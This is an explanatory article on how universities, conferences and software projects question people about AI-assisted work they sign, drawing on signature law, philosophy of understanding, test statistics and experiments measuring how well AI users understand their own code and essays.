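# Interactive questioning as a check that people understand the AI-assisted work they sign

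## What a signature claims and what questioning is meant to check

Interactive questioning is a way to check whether people understand the work they sign. The questioner asks the signer about the work and chooses later questions based on earlier answers. The signer is the person who puts their name to the work and accepts responsibility for it. Universities have examined candidates this way for centuries. Now that AI systems draft reports, program code, engineering designs and research papers, some universities, conferences and software projects use this method, or something close to it, with people who sign AI-assisted work, meaning work that an AI system produced entirely or in substantial part. The same concern motivates calls for meaningful human control, the requirement that people direct and answer for what an automated system does in practice, not only formally.

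*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), an ethics case from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), describes "Engineer A", a licensed environmental engineer who owes a client a report on a groundwater contaminant. The mentor who used to correct A's drafts has retired, so A gives the client's information to an AI system, which produces a first draft after a few prompts. A checks key facts against journal articles, searches the web for copied phrasing, changes some wording and applies a professional seal. The client finds the report satisfactory but remarks that it seems to have two authors, because the introduction is exceptionally polished while the section on the monitoring data could use some editing. A also uses an AI tool to draft design plans for the same site and gives them only a cursory look. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety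 features that local regulations require.

In the case as written, the client asks nothing further after the remark. The client could have asked why the report ranks one source of contamination above another, or which readings would have to be different for its conclusion to fail. The society's ethics board did not need such questions because it was given the facts of what A had done. It held that the report had stayed under A's direction and control and that A had failed in "responsible charge" of the plans. A real client has only the sealed document and must work out what A did from A's answers.

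### Four claims

How much the client would learn from A's answers depends on what the client took the seal to mean. The client might have taken it to mean authorship, that A produced the work, or understanding, that A grasps why the work says or does what it does. People show understanding by explaining the work, applying it and saying what would change if its assumptions changed. A reader may also take a signature as endorsement, meaning that the signer has personally considered and accepted the work's claims and decisions, or simply as acceptance of responsibility, a promise to answer for the work if it goes wrong.

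Lawyers have long distinguished between some of the things a signature can mean. The United Nations guide to its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce distinguishes signing to endorse authorship of a text from signing to associate oneself with a text somebody else wrote. A US rule on electronic records, *Signature manifestations* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires signers to state what their signature means, and gives review, approval, responsibility and authorship as examples. Neither list includes understanding. In *The Signature in Law*, a legal history, the closest idea is that a signature assures the recipient that the signer gave the contents their full attention. But a person can give a document, such as a mortgage, their full attention and still be far from understanding it.

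Each claim can be true when the others are false. A speechwriter is a speech's author but may disagree with every line. An expert witness may understand the opposing side's technical report perfectly and reject its conclusions. A minister who approves a flood-defence plan on the word of trusted advisers endorses it, perhaps reasonably, without being able to follow the hydrology. A programmer who reopens their own code after five years is still its author, even if they can't explain why it works.

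Software developers have built the separation between authorship and responsibility into their tools. The *AI Coding Assistants* policy of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" tag to a change. A human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, add the tag and take full responsibility. The documentation for Gerrit, a code-review system, describes another tag, "Acked-by", for people who had no direct part in preparing or handling a change but want to record their approval.

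A firm can also take responsibility for work without understanding it, and only after the work is delivered. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the price of a $290,000 government report that contained alleged AI-generated errors, including references to research papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The firm answered for the report, but nobody there can have understood what the nonexistent papers contributed to it.

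Other institutions combine several claims in one signature. Medical journals that follow ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the rules of an international committee of journal editors, require an author to have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and accepted accountability for all of it. Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the others. For example, a researcher who shows in conversation that they thoroughly understand the statistics has not shown that they approved the final text.

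### Why the finished work no longer settles the matter

Before AI assistance, readers could usually infer from the quality of a signed report that the signer understood it. Only someone who understood groundwater could write a competent analysis of groundwater data, and unless the signer had hired a ghostwriter, that person was probably the signer. Now that AI can help write the report, readers can no longer infer from its quality that the signer could have produced it or could tell whether it was wrong.

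Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) make this argument about research papers in *greCAPTCHA*, and add that the usual remedies do not show whether authors understand their work well enough to take responsibility for it. Ticking a box or signing a declaration records only that an author has accepted responsibility, and disclosing the use of an AI tool only tells the editor about the tool. This worry is already shaping policy in theoretical computer science. The organisers of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems while the authors understand neither the problem nor the reasons for studying it. They fear talks at which speakers cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

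*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes the same problem on a smaller scale, in a course at New York University's business school where students handed in thoughtful project analyses but then could not discuss them. According to the paper, the gap was too consistent to be explained by nerves. This is one instructor's impression of one course, so it is weak evidence of how common the gap is.

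### Turing's sonnet

The argument for using questions to check understanding predates AI-assisted work. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. He replied to Jefferson that without the second player, the game is a viva voce, which examiners already use to find out whether a person really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

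Turing imagined an interrogator questioning a witness about a sonnet whose opening line compares someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator replies that Mr Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's novel, reminds people of Christmas, which is a winter's day, and asks whether he would mind the comparison. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

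The exchange is effective because each question builds on the answer before it. When the witness appeals to metre, the interrogator finds a substitute that fits the metre, so the witness has to give a different reason. The witness then appeals to what winter suggests, and the interrogator finds a counterexample. Someone who had memorised a commentary on the poem might have the remark about scansion ready, but would be unlikely to have prepared for a question about Mr Pickwick.

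The interrogator in Turing's imagined viva speaks of "your sonnet", but the line is Shakespeare's, a point Turing does not discuss. Any attentive reader of Shakespeare could have given the witness's answers. The viva is therefore good evidence that the witness understands the line, but almost no evidence about who wrote it.

### Who asks, when, and what is at stake

One way institutions question signers is the oral examination, or viva voce, in which one or more examiners question a candidate about submitted work. A grade or degree usually depends on the result. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the examiners have the work in front of them, ask about it in person, and may also ask about the rest of the syllabus. A physics-style "oral defence" of code, described in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching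 and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), lasts at most ten minutes. The teacher first deletes every explanatory comment from the program, because AI-written code comes with fluent comments that a student could read aloud.

A follow-up interview has the narrower purpose of checking whether the student did the assignment, and the teacher does not mark the conversation. Koenders and Hsiao, in *A follow-up oral process interview*, advise teachers at Utrecht University on two versions. In one, the teacher picks perhaps 5 to 20 per cent of students at random and talks to them soon after submission, before grading. Because the selection is random, these students have little reason to feel accused. In the other, the teacher notices irregularities while grading, writes down questions about them and calls in the student concerned. If the answers are not convincing, the case goes to the board of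 examiners, and a charge of fraud may follow.

Some universities now include such interviews in their official procedures. Of the 55 university policies that *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) compares, 21 mention checks on a student's working process or oral checks. King's College London and University College London hold investigatory vivas. At the University of Limerick, Benini, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Oral assessment as a safeguard for academic integrity*, dropped the word "assessment" and called their version a "live review". Reviewers may ask about the decisions the student made and how the conclusion would change without a particular assumption. They may not ask new questions about the topic, because a weak student who wrote every word of the work might fail to answer them.

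An authorship quiz tests whether the person who submitted a text knows it as its author would. The questions are generated from the text, and no human questioner is involved while the signer is answering. In Payan and colleagues' greCAPTCHA, for example, an AI system reads a manuscript and the author's account of their own contribution, then writes questions that the author answers under supervision. In one type of question, the author picks the version of a claim that matches the paper; in another, the author justifies a choice the paper leaves unexplained. Journals could use the results in deciding what to publish, and universities in deciding whom to hire. Because the questions come from the manuscript and not from the author's last answer, this kind of quiz lacks the follow-up that Turing's example depends on.

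In code review, the questioners are the project's maintainers, who will have to work with the code if they accept it. They read each proposed change and ask about anything that puzzles them. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, which governs a widely used set of tools for building programming languages, lets contributors use any AI tool if they have read the output themselves and can answer questions about it during review. The immediate question is whether to accept the change, but the maintainers' time matters nearly as much to the project. Reviewers usually ask in writing, so a contributor can paste their questions into the same AI system that wrote the code, and the answers are then evidence about the system rather than about what the contributor understands. The LLVM developers are evidently aware of this, since they complain about people who pass feedback to a language model.

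STOC requires every paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without weighing its technical merits. AI tools may help with the slides, but the presenter must be an author. The videos save the conference from interviewing authors for every submission. They resemble these checks, but the speaker can rehearse and nobody can interrupt to ask a question.

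### How to tell whether a check works

Reliability, one of two properties that matter for any test, is the degree to which the same person would get the same result from other examiners, questions or occasions. If one examiner passes Engineer A on Monday and another fails them on Tuesday after asking about a different page, the client has learned more about the examiner or the page than about A. Researchers usually express reliability as a coefficient from 0, where results are pure chance, to 1, where they would repeat exactly.

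Validity is the degree to which a result reflects what the examiner set out to measure. Koenders and Hsiao give the example of an essay assignment meant to test whether students can write a clear paragraph. If students may have used AI, a good essay could reflect skill at writing or at prompting. A test can be highly reliable and still lack validity. For example, if signers are asked which of four numbers appears in their report's summary, their scores may hardly vary from day to day but measure only memory.

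Validity also depends on which of the four claims the examiner is checking. Payan and colleagues point out that an expert who had no part in a paper may answer questions about it correctly, while a contributor may struggle with a part that a co-author handled. Passing the expert is correct if the examiner is checking understanding, but a mistake if the examiner is checking authorship. The two are easy to confuse. The prototype examiner in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* is a chatbot that its developer instructed to question a student and then give a score from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the student is the author, although its evidence is mostly how well the student explains the work.

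When a check ends in pass or fail, two numbers describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the failure rate among signers who do not understand their work, and specificity is the pass rate among those who do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 signers do not understand their work. If 80 of them fail the questioning, its sensitivity is 80 per cent. If 810 of the other 900 pass, its specificity is 90 per cent. The remaining 90 are false positives, people who understand their work but fail.

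With those figures, the check fails 170 people, more than half of whom understood what they signed. If 500 of the 1,000 lacked understanding, the same check would fail 450 people, only 50 of them wrongly. A failed interview is therefore weaker evidence that a student lacks understanding when the teacher chose the student at random than when the teacher already had good grounds for suspicion, even if the questions and answers are identical.

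Some false positives come from anxiety, which Koenders and Hsiao note can impair a student's thinking in the interview. Benini and colleagues add that many students write better than they speak or are not working in their first language. To limit false positives, the Limerick group counts a gap between the written work and the spoken answers only when it is substantial and systematic. This protects nervous authors, but it also makes passing easier for signers who have learnt just enough to keep the gap small.

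## What answers can establish in principle

The argument for questioning signers fits in four lines:

1. A signer who understands the work will answer questions about it well.
2. A signer who does not understand it will answer badly.
3. The questioner can tell good answers from bad ones.
4. Therefore, a signer who answers well understands the work.

The conclusion follows even without line 1. If everyone who doesn't understand the work answers badly, and the questioner notices, then anyone who answers well must understand it. Line 1 matters when a signer answers badly, because without it that signer might still understand the work. A conference that only wants to keep authors who don't understand their papers off its programme could tolerate exceptions to line 1, though it would wrongly turn some authors away, but a university that opens fraud cases because of bad answers could not tolerate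 them.

Lines 1 to 3 all have exceptions. How many depends heavily on what the questioner asks.

### What understanding lets a person do

To choose good questions, a questioner needs to know what people who understand something can do that others can't. In *Understanding Why* and related work, the philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing a reason from understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) retells her example of a person who accepts on somebody's word that giving to charity is right because people owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two claims connect. Hills would say that this person lacks "cognitive control", because they can't manipulate the connection or draw inferences from it. A signer who takes both a conclusion and its justification from an AI system may be in the same position.

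*Understanding in Epistemology*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists six abilities that Hills associates with understanding why a conclusion holds. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation of the conclusion, explain it in their own words, infer the conclusion from the reason for it, and give the reason when told the conclusion. In a similar case, they can also infer a conclusion from the facts and identify the facts that explain a given conclusion. On the simplest reading, a person who lacks any of the six does not understand. Hills allows, however, that people can have these abilities to different degrees and that some cases may require other abilities as well.

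Sullivan's *Understanding* reports considerable agreement that understanding why something is so includes being able to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions. Philosophers dispute whether these abilities make understanding a form of practical know-how. Sullivan denies that they do, because ordinary knowledge involves abilities of the same kind, and Kareem Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial". A questioner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that people who understand something have such abilities.

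### Five questions about one report

Suppose a hospital's facilities manager signs a half-page risk report, drafted by an AI system, about the hospital's vaccine refrigerators. Over the past ten years the hospital has lost mains power twice a year on average. In monthly tests, the backup generator fails to start about one time in 50. Multiplying these figures gives a total loss of power about once in 25 years. Each loss would spoil £200,000 of vaccine, so the expected cost is £8,000 a year. A second generator would cost £15,000 a year, so the report recommends against buying one.

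The table shows five types of question that somebody could put to the manager, and roughly how they match Hills's abilities.

| Type of question | Example | A good answer | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | How often does the generator fail to start? | About one time in 50. | None of the six |
| Explain in your own words | Why would a total loss happen only once in 25 years? | Fifty power cuts take 25 years, and the generator fails in one of them. | Explaining the conclusion in one's own words |
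| Justify a choice | Why average over ten years and not just use last year's figure? | Power cuts are so rare that one year's count is mostly chance. | Supplying the reason for a given conclusion |
| Apply to a new case | A clinic has the same equipment and stock but loses power six times a year. Does the advice hold there? | No. The expected cost there is £24,000 a year, more than a second generator costs. | Reasoning about a similar case |
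| Change an assumption | What if the floods that cut the mains also reach the basement where the generator stands? | Both would fail together, so multiplying the two figures understates the risk. | Seeing what follows from the reason, and what no longer follows without it |

The remaining ability, following someone else's explanation, is easiest to test in conversation. The questioner might suggest that a second generator would halve the risk. A manager who is following would object that, if the generators fail independently, the risk would fall fiftyfold, because both would fail to start only once in 2,500 attempts.

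Recall questions are the weakest of the five because they mainly test memory, and a manager who understands the whole calculation may have forgotten a figure. The flood question is much harder to answer from memory. If one power cut in ten came from a flood that also stopped the generator, the refrigerators would lose power about once every four years, at an expected cost of roughly £47,000 a year. A second generator in the same basement would not prevent this, because it would flood too. A manager who points this out, rather than recommending the purchase on the basis of that cost, has gone beyond anything in the report. Stephen Grimm's account of understanding, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, centers on this ability to anticipate how a change in one part of a system will or will not affect the others.

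*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI examiner that applied these distinctions when questioning 247 students at Bar-Ilan University about programs they had submitted. In each 16-minute typed exchange, the examiner asked three questions about particular lines of the student's code. An answer earned 3 points for describing only what the code does and up to 5 for also explaining why. Course staff removed topics that a student could discuss using the assignment instructions alone.

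### Bad answers from people who understand

People who understand their work can still answer badly because they are nervous, are using an unfamiliar language, or have forgotten details. Sarne and colleagues addressed each of these problems separately. The student's code stays on the screen, and forgetting a variable name can't by itself bring an answer's score below 4. Students choose Hebrew or English and can revise what they type before submitting it. If a student writes that they are panicking or cannot continue, the examiner stops and the system computes no grade. However, a student whose mind goes blank but who never mentions panic still gets a low score.

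Some people may also understand things they cannot put into words. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to articulate reasons, and it sounds odd to say that somebody understands the US Civil War but can't explain anything about it. Grimm, however, argues that understanding can be inarticulate. After years of handling a hospital's generator, a technician might know how it will behave in a cold spell but be unable to say why. A questioner could allow for this by asking for a prediction or a demonstration. Written reports are a harder case, because the people who rely on them usually need reasons they can examine.

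Authorship doesn't guarantee good answers either. *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) reports that a third of the students questioned in an open online course struggled to explain small programs they had just submitted. Generative AI could not yet have written those programs. The researchers took the result as a sign of fragile learning, so many of these students may not have understood their programs. But it is risky to infer from a bad answer that somebody else did the work.

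For this reason, Sarne and colleagues record authorship separately from understanding and leave authorship out of the grade. One student's code showed strong signs of being machine-generated, but the student explained it well enough to score 92 and spoke about it as an author would. Another student scored 69, could not explain a statement that ends a loop, and said they had not written that line. The system referred the second case to staff without making a finding of misconduct.

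### Good answers from people who do not

Someone with enough general knowledge can answer some questions without having studied the work. Any competent statistician could explain why ten years of records are better than one without opening the hospital's report. Questions about the report's details are harder to answer this way. Someone persuasive enough can also pass without any expertise.

Good answers may also reflect study done after signing. Suppose the manager signs the report on Monday, learns on Tuesday that there will be questions, and spends the evening asking an AI system to explain the report. Philosophers disagree about how easily one person can pass understanding to another by telling. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass in the way knowledge does, while Grimm thinks it can if the listener already has the right concepts. On Grimm's view, a manager who is comfortable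 with probability might come to understand the whole report in a few minutes. Good answers on Wednesday would then be evidence that the manager understands the report by that day, but would not show whether the manager understood it when signing.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the check. A hospital that wants someone on staff who can explain the report has lost nothing, but a hospital that wants to know whether anyone thought about floods before the refrigerators went into service has learned very little. Sarne and colleagues accept preparation as a form of study, and rely on questions about design choices and altered conditions to keep people from passing with memorised explanations. Other researchers have tested experimentally how much a short period of study before a quiz helps.

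Outside help is worse, because the signer may then answer well without ever having understood the work. The Bar-Ilan students sat at locked workstations under two cameras, and staff found no violations in the recordings they sampled. Code reviewers seldom have such controls. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a 2026 survey of developers, found that 70.9 per cent would ask for clarification about non-trivial logic in human-written code, but only 50.0 per cent would do so for AI-written code. The paper interprets this to mean that clarification from the person who prompted the AI does not fully replace clarification from a human author. Respondents relied more on concrete checks of AI-written code, though some would reject a change until a human explained or implemented it.

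*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few good answers, given without outside help, can show that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of structured ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example reveals the mistake. The paper defines a "keystone" as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they understand the concept. Language models can misunderstand in other ways, so a model might define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

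Keystones are easier to find for haiku than for a newly drafted report, because teachers have seen the usual mistakes about haiku many times. Nobody has listed the ways to misunderstand the hospital's calculation. AI assistance also weakens one traditional keystone, the definition or explanation in a person's own words. Composing a clear explanation takes understanding, but a signer can memorize one that an AI system wrote without understanding it. Questioners therefore have more reason to ask signers to apply the explanation to something new.

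### What the questioner has to know

A questioner who doesn't know the subject may accept a smooth answer because it feels satisfying. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned that an explanation can resolve someone's perplexity and still be inadequate. Signers can mislead themselves in the same way and sincerely claim an understanding they don't have. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter achieves lift when they are far from the truth.

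Errors in the work also make answers harder to judge. Hills holds that nobody can understand why something is so if it isn't so. If floods do reach the generator, a manager who fluently explains the once-in-25-years figure understands how the AI system arrived at it but not how great the risk is. A questioner who has also overlooked the floods will mark the explanation as correct. The examiner built by Sarne and colleagues may drop a planned topic to ask about a flaw it detects in the code, but this doesn't help with flaws it misses.

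When the Bar-Ilan system marked the same transcripts repeatedly, its scores agreed almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.978. This is evidence that the marking was reliable, but not that it was valid, because no human examiner marked the same students.

### How much a pass or a fail should change

Since every line of the argument has exceptions, a questioner can only speak of probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a signer lacks understanding, given that the check flagged them. Take some invented figures: 20 of 100 signers lack understanding, and the check flags 70 per cent of those 20 and 10 per cent of the other 80. Then:

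P(lacks understanding, given a flag) = (0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

Rounded to whole people, the check flags 22 of the 100 signers, of whom 14 do not understand their work and 8 do. It passes the other 78, of whom 6 do not understand their work. A flag therefore raises the probability that a signer lacks understanding from 20 per cent to 64 per cent. A pass lowers it only to about 8 per cent, partly because most signers understood their work to begin with.

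As with failures, the reliability of a pass depends on how many people in the group lack understanding. If 50 of the 100 signers did, 60 would pass, and 15 of those 60 (one in four) would not understand what they had signed.

Outside help makes both results less informative. Suppose that, in the earlier group where 20 people lack understanding, half of the 14 whom the check would have caught get good answers from someone else. The check now flags 15 people, 8 of whom understand their work, and passes 85, 13 of whom do not. A flag is now more likely to be wrong than right, even though the honest signers have answered as before.

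### How many questions it takes

So far these calculations have treated understanding as all or nothing. Most signers probably understand some parts of their work and not others, especially when an AI system produces it faster than they can read it. The survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 140 of 202 developers, or 69 per cent, agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. The survey recorded opinions about reviewing, not how well developers understood the code, but code that nobody has time to read closely is likely to contain parts that its signer does not understand.

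Suppose a signer fails to understand a fraction f of the work. A question about a randomly chosen part misses the gaps with probability 1−f, and n independent questions all miss them with probability (1−f)^n. The chance that at least one question hits a gap is therefore:

1 − (1−f)^n

If f is 0.2, three questions, the number in the Bar-Ilan examination, have about a 49 per cent chance of hitting a gap. Five questions have about a 67 per cent chance, and ten about 89 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes 14 questions. Small gaps are far harder to find. If f is 0.05, reaching 95 per cent takes 59 questions, more than most oral examinations could fit in.

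These figures are optimistic, because a signer may bluff successfully when asked about a gap. If a question about a gap exposes it with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1−fd)^n. With f at 0.2 and d at 0.7, five questions expose a gap about 53 per cent of the time.

Both formulas assume that the questioner draws each question at random from the whole work, regardless of earlier questions. Under that assumption, it makes no difference whether the signer's gaps are scattered or all in one section. Interactive questioning breaks the assumption by design, because a follow-up usually stays on the passage that prompted it. Ten questions asked in pairs about five passages sample only five places, so the chance of finding a gap is about 67 per cent rather than 89.

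Follow-ups can still be worth the loss of breadth. Suppose a single question exposes an existing gap 30 per cent of the time, and a question with a follow-up does so 90 per cent of the time. With f at 0.2, ten single questions would expose at least one gap in about 46 per cent of cases, and five pairs would do so in about 63 per cent. If signers can rarely bluff through a single question, ten single questions do better.

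Dependence between questions can also help the questioner, as when the questioner never asks about the same claim twice. If the hospital report makes ten claims and the manager does not understand two of them, questions about five different claims chosen at random have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of those two. Sarne and colleagues similarly exclude repeated topics and spread questions across a student's files.

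If signers can predict the questions, they can study only the parts they expect to be asked about. The Bar-Ilan system varies the topics from student to student. Students who took the exam later did not score higher overall, so there was no sign that hearing about earlier questions had helped them.

The formula also gives every part of the work equal weight. For the hospital, the manager's understanding of how the vaccines were priced matters less than their understanding of floods, which could reverse the recommendation. A questioner with time for only five questions might ask one or two about the assumptions on which the decision depends and draw the rest at random, so that the manager can't safely prepare for those assumptions alone.

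## Experiments on how well people know the work AI helped them produce

Several experiments measure whether people who worked with AI know less about their work afterwards than people who worked without it. They often do, though the gap varies with how people used the AI and what the researchers asked them. These experiments can't show how many signers at a particular hospital or conference lack understanding of their work.

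### Finding errors in one's own code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people know code they have just produced. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew some Java. Each participant wrote one short program alone, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the two programs the participant had written, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the errors without help. The researchers varied which task went with which way of working, and kept the study's purpose secret until the coding was over so that nobody would study the code in preparation.

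Participants found 88.5 per cent of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80 per cent in code they had produced with the chatbot, and 66.9 per cent in unfamiliar code. After adjusting for skill and experience, the researchers estimated that finding one error took 32.5 seconds in self-written code, 41.6 seconds in chatbot-assisted code and 87.2 seconds in unfamiliar code. Performance on chatbot-assisted code was therefore much closer to performance on self-written code than on unfamiliar code. The study is too small to estimate the remaining gap precisely. The confidence interval for the time saved on self-written code, compared with chatbot-assisted code, runs from about 1 per cent to about 38 per cent.

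People who wrote their own programs found errors faster partly because they remembered the code. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3 per cent of the errors they found in self-written programs, against 34.3 per cent in AI-assisted ones. General skill also mattered, and a strong programmer who let the AI write the code could easily outperform a weak one who wrote every line. Each extra point on a five-point scale of self-rated programming skill was associated with 37 per cent less time per error, compared with 22 per cent less for writing the code oneself.

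Asking people whether they understood their code would have missed much of this. Of the 33 participants who rated their understanding, 18 gave both programs the same rating, 12 rated their self-written program higher and 3 rated the AI-assisted one higher. The ratings were somewhat informative, since people who gave higher ones found errors faster. But ten participants admitted they had checked the AI's code only superficially.

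All these programs were tiny, and some participants expected the gap to grow with larger ones. It may also grow with AI agents, which can build a whole project from a few instructions. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent users scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for.

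### Learning a new tool with and without AI

A signer who can describe the work may still know too little about the subject to judge it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured this broader knowledge in 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing Python programs that do several things at once. They randomly gave half the programmers an AI assistant that could write complete solutions, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz covered Trio's concepts, what pieces of code do and why faulty code fails.

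The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the group without AI, although 4.15 points out of 27 is nearer 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because the typical participant without AI ran into three errors while working and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one.

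The researchers assigned AI access at random, so access probably caused the lower average in this setting. But the quiz covered the library, not the programs that participants had just written, and some low scorers might have been able to explain their own twenty lines. The result is evidence that AI users were less prepared to notice a mistake, but weaker evidence that they couldn't say what their code did.

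Results within the AI group also varied widely around the average. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
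| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The twelve people who mostly asked about concepts or wanted explanations averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. Participants chose their own way of working, so these averages don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out this self-selection, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) treats the comparison between patterns as descriptive only. More curious or more capable programmers may have asked more questions, and they might have scored well anyway. The groups are also very small, and an average of 86 per cent from two people is weak evidence.

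Still, the table illustrates why disclosing AI use is a poor substitute for questioning. Six people had the AI write their code from the start, and all six could truthfully have made the same disclosure. But the two who later asked about the code did far better on the quiz than the four who did not.

The pilot studies suggest that telling people not to use AI may not be enough to make a quiz reliable. In the first, 35 per cent of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did, and some people used AI on the quiz itself. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings before they could trust the scores.

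### When AI users know as much as others

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's result, using the same AI model, GPT-4o. They gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the sessions allowed AI and half forbade it. On a short test afterwards, taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent.

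Contractor and Reyes attribute 40 per cent of that lead to cheating. Students who had been free to use AI while learning were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the test. A week later, when nobody had access to AI, the lead was 3.7 points and only weakly significant (p < 0.10). A cautious reading is that AI access did not harm these students' knowledge and may have helped a little.

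One likely reason the same model helped students and hurt programmers is that they used it for different things. At Middlebury, 44 per cent of the students with access said they had used AI to explain concepts and only 16 per cent to draft text, though the chat logs show more drafting than students reported. Those who mainly sought explanations or feedback gained on the test. Those who mainly had the AI draft text wrote better essays that day, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without AI. Contractor and Reyes call these patterns suggestive because the experiment was too small to compare subgroups reliably, and here too the students chose how to use the tool.

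Larger trials are consistent with the same explanation but do not settle whether it is correct. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a study by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved people's performance while they had it but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much the writers learned, so readers could no longer take a better essay as a sign of a better-informed writer.

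Oertel and colleagues also mention two smaller programming studies. One, with 21 participants, found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI. In the other, with 15 participants, an AI assistant improved performance but not comprehension, though people who often stopped to verify the results understood more. Studies this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

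Warning people that they will be questioned may also help. In three experiments by Oertel and colleagues, each with 172 participants, people who handed mental work over to an external aid performed better at the time but worse on an unexpected memory test. When the experimenters announced the test in advance and made people use the aid, the memory loss almost disappeared. If the same holds for AI-assisted work, an organisation could reduce the loss by telling signers in advance that it will question them.

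### Quoting one's own essay

Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) tested a much narrower kind of knowledge, whether people could quote from their own essays. At the MIT Media Lab, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no aid, while sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had trouble recalling what they had written and felt the least ownership of it. They also showed the weakest connectivity across the brain networks involved in memory and attention.

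The study had proper comparison groups, but quoting tests memory for wording and is weak evidence of understanding. Authorship quizzes usually test more than quotation. Psychologists have known for decades that people recognise material they generated themselves better than material they only read or heard, so anyone who copies sentences from a chatbot or a textbook should find them harder to quote than sentences they wrote themselves.

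The sample is also small for a comparison of three conditions. The claim that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote unaided has even less support, since only 18 people took part in the last session. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) argues for a more conservative reading of the results. The finding about recall is the easiest to believe because older research would have predicted it, but for the same reason it adds little to what a questioner should already suspect about signers who paste in text.

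### High marks and weak recall

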